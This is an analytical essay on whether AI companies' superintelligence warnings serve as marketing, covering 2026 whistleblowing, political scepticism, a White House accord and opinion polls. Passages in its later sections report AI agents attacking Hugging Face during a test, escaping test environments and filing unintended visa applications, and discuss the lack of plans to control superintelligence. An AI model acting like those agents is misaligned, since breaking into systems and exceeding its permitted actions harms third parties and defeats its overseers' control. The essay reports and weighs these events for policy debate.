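There is better evidence that companies have used talk of future AI to shape regulation, and the clearest examples date from 2023. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, examined the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with leading AI developers. As OpenAI and others had wanted, the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so they placed few demands on products already on sale. Members of both parties praised the frankness of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,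 when he testified to Congress that year. He proposed that the government license powerful future systems but not current ones, and he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright, issues that affected OpenAI's profits immediately. Licences would also have been harder to get for a small rival or an open-source project than for a company of OpenAI's size.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace the extinction narrative through later policy. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament that September. A year later the Commission appointed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shares the concern, to chair one of the groups writing its code of practice for AI. In California the Center helped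 to draft a bill, SB 1047, aimed at models more advanced than any yet built.

These examples show that the narrative influenced policy, but they are weaker evidence that companies were responsible for that influence. The people who brought the narrative to government were mostly campaigners and academics. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have imposed mandatory safety tests and legal liability on the companies, so a company that wanted lenient rules would have had little reason to write it.

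### Promises as tools

Sociologists of technology have long studied how forecasts raise money. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup and three colleagues, sets out the field's main ideas, chiefly that expectations about the future affect the present. They attract funds and allies, guide researchers' choice of work and persuade officials to make room for the technology. They can also become obligations, because people who accept money to build something by a certain date then have to try. A standard example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every couple of years. Chipmakers planned around it because they expected their rivals to do so, which helped keep it true for decades. An essay from 4S, a society for the social study of science, adds that excitement about an innovation creates pressure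 to respond faster and can cloud people's judgement.

This theory describes AI insiders well. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel locked into a race, because they believe that somebody less responsible will otherwise get there first. Their expectation that superintelligence is coming is one of the reasons they are trying to build it. The theory fits users less well, since a firm that buys an AI system to answer customers' emails only has to expect the system to save money. Even outsiders who oppose the technology can make the forecast look more respectable, as a minister does by creating a taskforce on superintelligence.

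The theory was never meant to identify which expectations are false. O'Sullivan argues that AGI forecasts become self-fulfilling by drawing money and researchers towards AGI and away from other kinds of AI. He means this as a criticism, but if he is right, the sales pitch makes some form of AGI more likely.

Heaven (2025) is more hostile in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay in MIT Technology Review. He calls a machine that is smarter than humans and can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", and he thinks that belief in it resembles conspiracy thinking in other ways. He also quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who points out that computers and the internet existed when people promoted them as the future, while AGI does not. This is true, but the aeroplane did not exist in 1900 either. The comparison with conspiracy thinking is more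 convincing when applied to belief that survives every failed prediction, and O'Sullivan notes that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. Even so, a forecast with a date and a definition can be publicly proved wrong, unlike a successful conspiracy theory. The newsletter Big Technology also turns the label around, applying it to people who believe that the warnings are marketing.

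### Who is certain about a technology

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described how confidence in the missiles' accuracy varied with people's distance from the work. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how the tests could mislead, and many had private doubts. People who were committed to the missiles but only used the figures were more confident. Outsiders were also doubtful. They included opponents of nuclear weapons and supporters of manned bombers, who had a rival technology to defend. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the curve starts high, dips and rises again. MacKenzie, who sketched this curve without survey data, called the dip the "certainty trough".

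If AI follows this pattern, the researchers who train the models should be less sure about them than the investors and ministers who rely on what the researchers say. This seems true of the claim that companies will be able to control a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, says the company has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

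MacKenzie found that the engineers who built missiles were less certain of their accuracy than the officers who read the accuracy figures. That pattern doesn't seem to hold for the claim that superintelligence is coming, because Coxon and Hubinger take the possibility more seriously than most people who only use chatbots. One explanation is that MacKenzie's engineers had a missile they could test, but nobody has a superintelligence. A researcher at Anthropic has inside knowledge of today's language models, but in predicting what their successors will do, he may be more like the officer, committed to a programme and dependent on extrapolations. Companies also tend to hire people who already believe in their goals, so some of the staff's confidence may predate their jobs.

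The nearest equivalents to the people in the middle of the curve are investors and executives who have committed their budgets to AI. An illustrator who tries an image generator once a month doesn't belong there, because MacKenzie meant people committed to the technology. Among the doubters, LeCun resembles the supporters of bombers, since he thinks language models are a dead end and wants the field to build world models. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, doesn't fit anywhere on the curve. He has been an outsider to the companies since he left Google in 2023, yet he has been among the people most alarmed about AI.

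### The dispute of September 2026

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* reports that he also wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," and said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but are more frightened in private.

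According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

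Sceptics who saw the warnings as marketing made different arguments. Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, asked whether people should trust warnings that "some in the tech industry want us to believe", and recommended caution. Richard Seymour, in a Jacobin article summarised by the Italian magazine Internazionale, called the warnings criti-hype. He argued that they make the companies look exceptional and justify the race, since a careful company that slowed down would let careless ones take the lead. Prospect mainly blamed credulous journalists, but conceded that the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth. The suspicion extended beyond the left. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* identified the pitch in Coxon's television interviews as his request for government regulation.

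The marketing theory does not explain Coxon's own motives well. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had left Anthropic after four months and that employees had to stay six before any of their shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He may have gained in other ways. Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though it adds that this does not invalidate their warnings. But these rewards would give Coxon a reason to promote himself, not Anthropic.

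The researchers' statements are also hard to explain as advertising. Saying that a product could kill everyone does imply that it is powerful, but saying that there is no plan for controlling it damages Anthropic's main claim against its rivals, that it is the careful company. In O'Sullivan's version of the argument, the companies pose as "reluctant guardians" of humanity. This works only if the public believes the companies can guard humanity, and Coxon and Hubinger told the public that the companies could not.

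Amodei's essay fits O'Sullivan's description much better. The head of a leading company says that the technology is dangerous and proposes how to manage it, and an agreement on the pace of development could suit the companies already ahead. Yet evaluators working inside Anthropic might find things that it would rather nobody saw. Its commitment will be more credible if it accepts that risk by giving them real access and letting them publish. Keeping them away from anything embarrassing would give the sceptics strong evidence.

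Coxon's remark about private fear suggests a test that doesn't require guessing at anyone's character. If the warnings are a sales technique, executives should sound more alarmed in public than among colleagues. Coxon says they sound more alarmed among colleagues. His account is so far uncorroborated, but internal messages could help test it if they leak or if courts order companies to produce them.

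### Three replies to the argument

Defenders of the warnings often say that the idea of superintelligence is older than the companies. O'Sullivan tells this history himself. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of a coming technological "singularity", and in the 1960s I. J. Good developed the idea of a machine that improves its own design. Lawfare, discussing a book by the science writer Adam Becker, adds the novelist Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who held much of the same vision long before ChatGPT.

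The idea of superintelligence is too old to have started as a sales pitch, but it could have become one later, and commercial interests may have helped it to spread. O'Sullivan argues that it spread because effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, paid for research on it and encouraged its members to take jobs in government and the big laboratories. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI mythology* goes further and says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. Both claims could be true even if the people involved had nothing to sell.

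A second reply is that academics without a financial stake agree with the warnings. The usual example is Hinton, who said he left Google so that he could speak freely and has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. O'Sullivan answers that universities want the industry's money and that young researchers follow the grants. This may explain some careers, but it hardly explains that of Hinton, a Nobel laureate who gave up his job in his seventies. Prospect admits that nobody can dismiss him as a foot soldier, but objects that few cognitive scientists share his suspicion that today's AI is conscious. That is a reason to question his judgement about consciousness, but it doesn't suggest that he has a financial motive.

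Sceptics can extend the charge of salesmanship to anyone who warns about superintelligence, by saying that employees do so because they own shares, former employees because they want book deals, and professors because they want grants. But sceptics who do this would dismiss every warning, including a correct one.

The third reply is that the warnings hurt the companies. Big Technology makes this case most directly, arguing that if the warnings are marketing, they are a massive failure. OpenAI and Anthropic have to grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public, and a pause would hinder both. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former Treasury minister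 in Britain called for an international treaty. Nobody knows yet what this will cost the companies. Neither company's shares were trading on an exchange, so no share price could show the damage directly, and a fall in another technology company's shares could have many causes.

Warnings that ended up hurting the companies could still have been meant as marketing, since the harm may have come as a surprise. When Altman warned Congress in 2023, he won praise from both parties and prompted a debate about hypothetical systems. By September 2026 the public was much less friendly. Lichtenberg reports that majority opinion had turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, in February and March, and that polls by September found at least 71 percent against having one nearby. An executive could reasonably have thought in 2023 that talk of danger would make his company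 look important, but by 2026 the same talk was more likely to lead to a bill in the Senate. The marketing theory is therefore more plausible for the earlier warnings than for the later ones.

The change in public mood also helps explain why Coxon reached so many people. His post had more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a claim seeming more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claims, and it can be explained without a marketing campaign.

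Fear of extinction and concern about present harms rose together in 2026, which is a difficulty for the argument about distraction. If the fear had crowded out the concern, one should have fallen as the other rose. People who were already angry about electricity bills seem to have been more receptive to warnings that the industry was dangerous in other ways. While those warnings multiplied, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict new data centres.

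### Motives and possibility

The argument shows that AI companies have an interest in talking about superintelligence, and O'Shaughnessy's examples from 2023 show them benefiting from it, but this does not mean the speakers are insincere. Even Newport calls the people who warn of extinction "true believers". Companies can also profit from sincere belief. If investors prefer founders with grand visions, and those founders recruit people who share them, an AI company's staff will issue warnings in good faith whether or not the danger is real, which is about as bad for a listener as dishonesty.

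A warning that helps a company sell its technology is not evidence against the danger. Sceptics often forget this when they move from "they would say that" to "so it isn't true". Warnings that double as requests for money have a mixed record. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and asked him to support the research. The warning attracted government money, and the bomb worked. In the 1980s another physicist, Edward Teller, promised the Reagan administration a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. He also got his money, but the weapon never worked. To know in advance which of them was right, people had to look at the physics.

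The word criti-hype can hide this problem, because calling a warning criti-hype already implies that it exaggerates. Critics have to show the exaggeration separately before the word applies. If superintelligence could in fact kill everyone, Coxon's post was just a warning. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who are themselves severe critics of the technology industry, worry in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that other critics spend too much effort on exposing hype and too little on understanding what is going on.

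O'Sullivan is fairly open about the limits of his case. He writes that the fundamental question is who benefits from our belief that AGI is coming, and he leaves aside whether it is. Other critics also make claims about the technology, and whether these are sound doesn't depend on the companies' motives. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that hardly any discussed the chips, money and political conditions that a runaway AI would depend on. Identifying this gap in the research doesn't require any opinion of Altman. Bareis and colleagues also argue that numerical estimates make speculation seem objective. Big Technology agrees, and regards figures like Hubinger's as guesses expressed as percentages. His figure is useful as a sign of how worried someone in his position is, but not as a measure of how often civilisations in our situation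 survive.

Seymour also argues that a language model has no will or lasting purposes of its own, so the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 had not rebelled. He says OpenAI had connected them to tools and relaxed their restrictions, and they did what it had set them up to do. A safety researcher could accept nearly all of this and still worry, because a system that breaks into another company while pursuing the goal of a test is dangerous whether or not it has a will.

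Seymour also objects to OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He says that the models had started from results by two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, that the work had not been peer reviewed, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. OpenAI had a strong incentive to make the announcement sound impressive, but mathematicians can check the proof regardless of the company's motives.

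## Who gains from doubt and who gains from belief

People can profit from doubt about superintelligence as well as from belief in it. A company that sells chips for AI wants customers to believe that AI will be powerful, but it loses money if they become frightened enough to stop building it. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered who might spread doubt for such reasons.

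### Baum's warning

Baum calls scepticism politicised when someone expresses it in public for a purpose other than understanding the topic better. Intellectual scepticism aims at understanding, and he thinks it is essential to scholarship. One statement can serve both purposes.

Unlike motivated scepticism, politicised scepticism is about what people say, whatever they believe. The illustrator who looks for flaws only in unwelcome studies has persuaded herself, but a lobbyist who casts doubt on a danger may privately think it is real. An interest can therefore change what a speaker believes or only what he says, and if he is persuasive, it can also change what his audience believes. Evidence of one of these effects is not evidence of the others.

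Baum's main precedent is tobacco. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, the heads of several American cigarette companies met in December 1953 because scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly. As long as officials thought the question was still open, the companies didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe. Baum traces the same strategy through later disputes about acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals that harm the nervous system. Companies usually worked alongside people who opposed regulation on principle, and they tried to influence officials and the public more than scientists.

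In 2018 Baum found only hints of motivated scepticism in the debate about superintelligence. Some came from AI researchers, whose field had lost support after promising too much. Britain's Science Research Council, for example, sharply cut its AI funding after a critical report in 1973. Researchers who played down superintelligence may have been trying to prevent another disappointment. Baum also suspected that the psychologist Steven Pinker had shaped his doubts about superintelligence to fit a larger story of human progress, but admitted that he had no evidence of Pinker's motives. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), had also expressed doubts. One observer guessed that he wanted people to believe software was under control while Facebook was in trouble over fake news. Baum said this might be only conjecture.

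Baum expected companies to do much more to spread doubt if AGI became profitable and regulation threatened the profits. He thought they would mostly question the danger, because they would still want to advertise the benefits, while academics worried about their reputations would be more likely to doubt that superintelligence was possible. A survey had found that only two of 45 AGI projects dismissed concerns about risk, but this did not reassure him much, because ExxonMobil's scientists had confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity campaigns questioned it. Baum also saw that AI companies might instead express concern in order to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. In this he also anticipated O'Sullivan's complaint about "reluctant guardians".

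Baum thought that politicised doubt about superintelligence could be even more effective than doubt about tobacco. Many of the experts on the danger are the people who would build superintelligence, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had studied whether it causes cancer. The uncertainty would also last longer, because forecasts of global warming rest on fairly simple physics that scientists can demonstrate in a laboratory, while nobody has an equally simple theory of intelligence.

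The lack of such a theory also limits the comparison with tobacco. Cigarette companies resisted findings about a product that millions of people already used. Nobody has studied a superintelligence, so someone who doubts that it is coming, or that it would be dangerous, is usually disputing a forecast. Baum says he takes no side on whether the sceptics are right, but comparing them to tobacco lobbyists comes close to implying that they are wrong. Baum also has an interest in the debate, since an institute that studies catastrophes depends on people taking them seriously.

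Baum's proposals were mild. Honest sceptics could turn down speaking invitations from people who wanted to use them. Experts could try harder to reach a consensus and then publicise it. Campaigners could approach AI companies before the companies had settled on a policy. A companion paper dealt with false claims about superintelligence. Baum explained in *October Newsletter* that it concentrated on stopping these claims from spreading, because psychologists have found misinformation hard to correct once people believe it. He also argued that governments should not wait for proof that superintelligence would be catastrophic, since by then it could be too late. This is reasonable if the danger is already plausible. But a sceptic could object that if a claim needs no evidence when the feared disaster is large enough, governments would have to act on every sufficiently frightening story.

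### The doubters of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Donald Trump posted that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX". He later suggested that the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he blamed a conspiracy that made only China happy. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) adds that he put warnings about AI in the same category as the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

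That day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage in Los Angeles at the All-In Summit, a conference run by venture capitalists. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that the robots would not take over. Huang agreed and said that Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (Raj, 2026) reports Huang's argument that whistleblowing is fine but predictions about the future are less so, because they are "not grounded in science".

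Baum was right that opponents of regulation would find it useful to cast doubt on AI's dangers. Trump still expected AI to be powerful, and the Journal quotes him predicting that AI and data centres would be a greater engine of economic development than oil, gold or the internet. But Baum mainly suspected AI companies, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the danger was real. The loudest doubts came from one of their suppliers and from the president. AlgorithmWatch had noticed a similar difference between social media companies and AI executives. When Meta and YouTube were accused in court of designing addictive products, their experts argued, much as the tobacco companies had, that the evidence was too weak, whereas AI executives discussing existential risk did not ask for more research.

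Trump did not ask for more research either. Cigarette companies that called for further studies wanted the public to suspend judgement, whereas someone who calls a warning a hoax wants the public to reject it. Huang's remark about science is closer to the tobacco companies' argument, but it also counts against the claim he was agreeing with. If nobody can scientifically predict what AI will do, Trump has no better basis for promising that robots will not take over than Hubinger has for his figure of more than 10 percent.

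It is hard to say whether Trump's scepticism was politicised in Baum's sense, because that depends on his purpose. He gave a political reason for objecting to the warnings, saying that America was far ahead of other countries and nobody should "kill the Golden Goose". This is a reason to want people not to worry about AI, but it has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control. Trump may still sincerely believe that it could not, since people often give bad arguments for things they would have believed anyway.

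### The request for regulation

Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, were suspicious of the companies' request for regulation, but for different reasons. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could drive them into bankruptcy. Vance told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about so many companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

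If the rules the companies requested would ruin them, they were asking for something against their own interest, which gave Trump a reason to take their warnings more seriously. Instead, he questioned the executives' business sense. If Vance is right that the request hides some advantage for the companies, it is weak evidence of danger. The same rules could ruin some companies and help others, but they could not do both to the same company. Trump and Vance might have had different rules in mind, since neither named any.

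Others took the executives' warnings as a confession. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, said the "Oligarchs" were finally being forced to admit they had lied about the dangers of acceleration without guardrails. Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat and former White House chief of staff, called Amodei's essay an admission that the industry was driving in the dark with its headlights off. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* reports less flattering explanations from unnamed experts, who suspected that the warnings were hype before Anthropic sold shares to the public, a way to let the companies regulate themselves, or an attempt to slow down their challengers. Bannon trusts the companies no more than these experts do, but he thinks the executives had concealed a real danger, so their admission increases his alarm.

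The details of a proposal would help to settle whose interpretation is right. A licence that only rich companies could afford would support Vance's suspicion. A limit on training the most capable models would hurt the leading companies most, so their support for it would be hard to explain as a trick.

Huang made a good point against the companies when he said they could pause voluntarily if they felt out of control. When a company asks the government to stop it but carries on anyway, people will naturally wonder how frightened it is. But in a race, each company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. When Altman endorsed a slower pace, he asked the American government to help with international coordination, which no company could arrange by itself. Huang's point therefore doesn't show the companies were insincere, though it would count against one that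 refused to slow down even when its rivals had agreed to.

### Whose interests favour which belief

Many interests favour one belief about superintelligence and count against another. These are rough tendencies for five groups whose motives people often question:

| Group | If the public thinks very powerful AI is near | If the public thinks it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers and investors | They gain orders and higher share prices | They lose if construction slows |
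| Laboratory staff with shares | They gain money and importance | They may seem more important, but a pause would cost them |
| Politicians who back the industry | They can claim credit for a boom | They have to explain why they did not act |
| Writers, artists and academics whose work is threatened | They may lose clients, students and standing | They may gain protection |
| Campaigners and whistleblowers | Their cause looks urgent | They gain an audience and donors |

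The interest is easy to see in each case, but the people who make these accusations rarely try to show that it changed what anyone believes, which is much harder.

Nvidia's shares lost 3.4 percent on the day of Trump's call, as American technology stocks fell on fears that spending on AI would slow down. This is good evidence that Nvidia would suffer from a slowdown, but it does not show why Huang thinks the risks are overblown. He may think so because he sells chips, or because he has watched many forecasts fail as an engineer. He also called Coxon courageous and said that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously, which would not obviously protect Nvidia's share price.

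Huang and Trump each had a reason to please the other. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Chris Van Hollen confronted Huang about Nvidia's $25 million donation to the president's ballroom project and Huang's attendance at a fundraising dinner that reportedly cost $1 million a plate. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang disclosed that Trump had phoned him twice during his brief absence as chief executive, and that Vance had offered to have officials give Nvidia's board assurances about his return. These ties could explain why Huang and Trump supported each other in public, but they do not show that either would otherwise have been more afraid of AI.

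Critics usually accuse people who work in the laboratories of sincere self-deception. In an essay about motives on both sides, Kumar, Themelis and two colleagues from a philosophy and psychology research group at Boston University write that Musk, Altman and Amodei are not necessarily lying and have more likely come to believe their own hype. One of their examples is Musk's remark in early 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year. Their evidence for self-deception is that these men would benefit enormously if everyone else believed them, but that would also be true if the forecasts were honest and well founded.

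If a survey found that employees with more shares expect superintelligence sooner, owning shares might have influenced their forecasts, or they might have accepted shares instead of salary because they already expected it. Following the same people over time would reveal more, by showing whether their forecasts changed when they received or sold shares.

A change of business strategy raises the same difficulty. Baum counted Zuckerberg among the sceptics in 2018, but by 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was announcing that superintelligence was coming. Meta had by then acquired a large commercial interest in AI. But AI had also improved a great deal, so a company without that interest might have changed its mind too.

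Politicians also have clear interests. Building data centres and other AI infrastructure accounted for a large share of economic growth in Trump's second term, so any slowdown would hurt his record. Basu thinks Trump regards the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Democrats gained from the opposite position, because Trump's dismissal of the risks gave them an issue for the November mid-term elections. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the Democrats in the House of Representatives, said the danger was "very real, despite what Donald Trump has to say". These interests are not evidence that Trump or Jeffries was insincere.

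The philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors in the Boston group make the most detailed case that doubters engage in motivated reasoning. Kumar and colleagues argue that AI threatens the income and status of academics, writers and artists, who become anxious and angry and so accept weak arguments against it. Newspapers and social media offer plenty of these arguments, which then spread to colleagues whose jobs are safe. Some of those colleagues reasonably defer to people they respect, while others want to show which side they are on.

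Their evidence is mainly that the arguments are bad. On the environment, for example, they calculate that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American produces 14 tonnes a year in total. They also point out that data centres have existed for decades, but environmental complaints about them surged only after people became angry about AI. The timing is suggestive, but AI has also made people expect data centres to grow much faster, and they acknowledge forecasts that the environmental toll of data centres will double or triple within five years. Some of the new complaints may be a response to that growth.

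Even if an argument is as weak as Kumar and colleagues say, people may have accepted it out of ignorance or because they trusted a friend. Kumar and colleagues do not compare threatened people with unthreatened people who started with the same opinion of AI, and they say that identifying a motive does not refute anyone's argument. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers would certainly be biased, but they might also know about mistakes Uber's drivers make on certain streets.

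The argument also bears only indirectly on superintelligence. The critics in the essay complain that chatbots are unreliable, consume too much energy and depend on stolen work. These complaints could be true even if chatbots are an early step towards superintelligence, and disproving them would not show that superintelligence is possible. Kumar and colleagues themselves include human extinction among the worries that deserve to be taken seriously. It is also not obvious which belief a person threatened by AI would prefer. A translator who has lost half her clients to AI may want to think it is useless, but losing them is unusually good evidence that they find it useful. If she wants the government to restrict AI, she may do better to argue that it is dangerously powerful.

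Campaigners attract the same suspicion. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. In September he and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the election season and competition from open-source AI. Campaign groups need donors, and a person who resigns from Anthropic with a warning will attract attention. But proof of coordination would not show that the campaigners had exaggerated, because people who sincerely fear a catastrophe would probably coordinate too.

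### The White House after the accord

Even on the phone to Huang, Trump conceded that "we have to be a little bit careful". At the White House two weeks later, on 29 September, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with him that he called "morally binding". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that on the same day he signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The government therefore now officially calls existing AI superintelligence, though not in Bostrom's sense. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Sparks Backlash from Critics* (2026) reports that in late November Trump rebuked a Fox News presenter for saying "artificial".

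The administration's policy changed more than its vocabulary. On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to make recommendations. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its remit includes both the risks of AI and the possible harm from excessive regulation. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the group commissioned a study of risks, and RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists "model control and accountability" as one of the study's three areas. Clayton said that Sacks would lead a risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Because Sacks suggested that the alarm was a psyop, his report will be hard to dismiss as doomer propaganda if he finds serious risks, but people who were already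 worried will learn little from it if he finds none.

Clayton himself sounded very different from Trump in September. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that Americans want the government to police AI, and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He was considering whether to require companies to report incidents, partly because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

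By mid-November the group was discussing attacks by AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that the administration had still not announced any mandatory reporting. On 3 December officials met the companies again and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of its board is meant to review its compliance by the same date. The companies' controls are supposed to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

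So the White House has accepted that today's AI agents can do things their makers did not intend, which is a much weaker claim than that a future system could take over the world. Someone could support every control in the accord and still call the idea of a takeover a hoax.

The reasons for the change are uncertain, because the administration could have signed the accord out of concern about the incidents or in response to political pressure. The incidents gave officials a good reason to worry, but a University of Massachusetts poll had also found that only 23 percent of Americans approved of Trump's handling of AI, while 57 percent disapproved. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, after the accord was signed, so the result cannot explain it, though fear of losing might.

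## What surveys show about distrust and belief

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 74% of American adults have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 47% of adults must therefore hold both views, which means that most of those who distrust the leaders are also concerned about the danger.

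### How many people hold both views

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans distrust the leaders and 73% are concerned about human survival. The other 26% either trust the leaders or gave no answer, so even if all of them are concerned, 47% of Americans (73 minus 26) must hold both views. That minimum is almost two-thirds of those who distrust the leaders. If both of Quinnipiac's figures were three points too high, it would still be 41%.

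Distrust and disbelief therefore do not always go together, though they may still be related. The share of Americans who both distrust the leaders and are concerned could be anywhere between 47% and 73%. If it is 47%, people who distrust the leaders are less likely to be concerned than those who do not (64% compared with 100%). If it is 73%, everyone who is concerned also distrusts the leaders. If the two opinions are unrelated, the share is about 54%.

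The calculation doesn't show an overlap between people with stronger opinions. Quinnipiac found that 45% have no trust in the leaders at all and 38% are very concerned about human survival. These figures add up to less than 100%, so they could describe entirely different people. Some people probably hold both views, but the published totals don't prove it.

Distrust of AI companies may even be a reason to fear AI. People who live near a chemical plant will worry more about it if they think its managers lie about leaks. Similarly, someone who thinks AI executives are reckless has more reason to fear powerful AI than someone who thinks they are careful. Distrust is a reason to doubt the danger only when a person suspects the executives of inventing it.

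### What people are worried about

People can be concerned about human survival without believing in superintelligence. Someone who gives superintelligence a 5% chance can reasonably be concerned about it, just as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. AI might also threaten human survival without being smarter than people in nearly every field, for example if someone used it to design a virus.

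Many of Quinnipiac's respondents seem to have had something like this in mind. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. From these totals, we can be sure only that at least about 6% of Americans are both concerned about human survival and more worried about agents than about misuse. We can't be sure that any of that 6% distrust the companies.

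Quinnipiac's question about misuse and agents made people choose between the two, so it recorded only the greater worry of anyone who fears both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll from the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Someone who worries a great deal about agents but slightly more about terrorists would count as worried about agents in the CBS poll but not in Quinnipiac's.

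The level of concern also depends on how pollsters describe the danger. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Only 45% were very or somewhat concerned, far fewer than Quinnipiac's 73%. YouGov's question describes a definite catastrophe, while Quinnipiac's covers anything that could threaten survival. YouGov also let people say they were not sure, and 18% did. Quinnipiac's poll came after Coxon's resignation, which may have changed some people's minds. Nobody can tell from the two polls how much each difference mattered.

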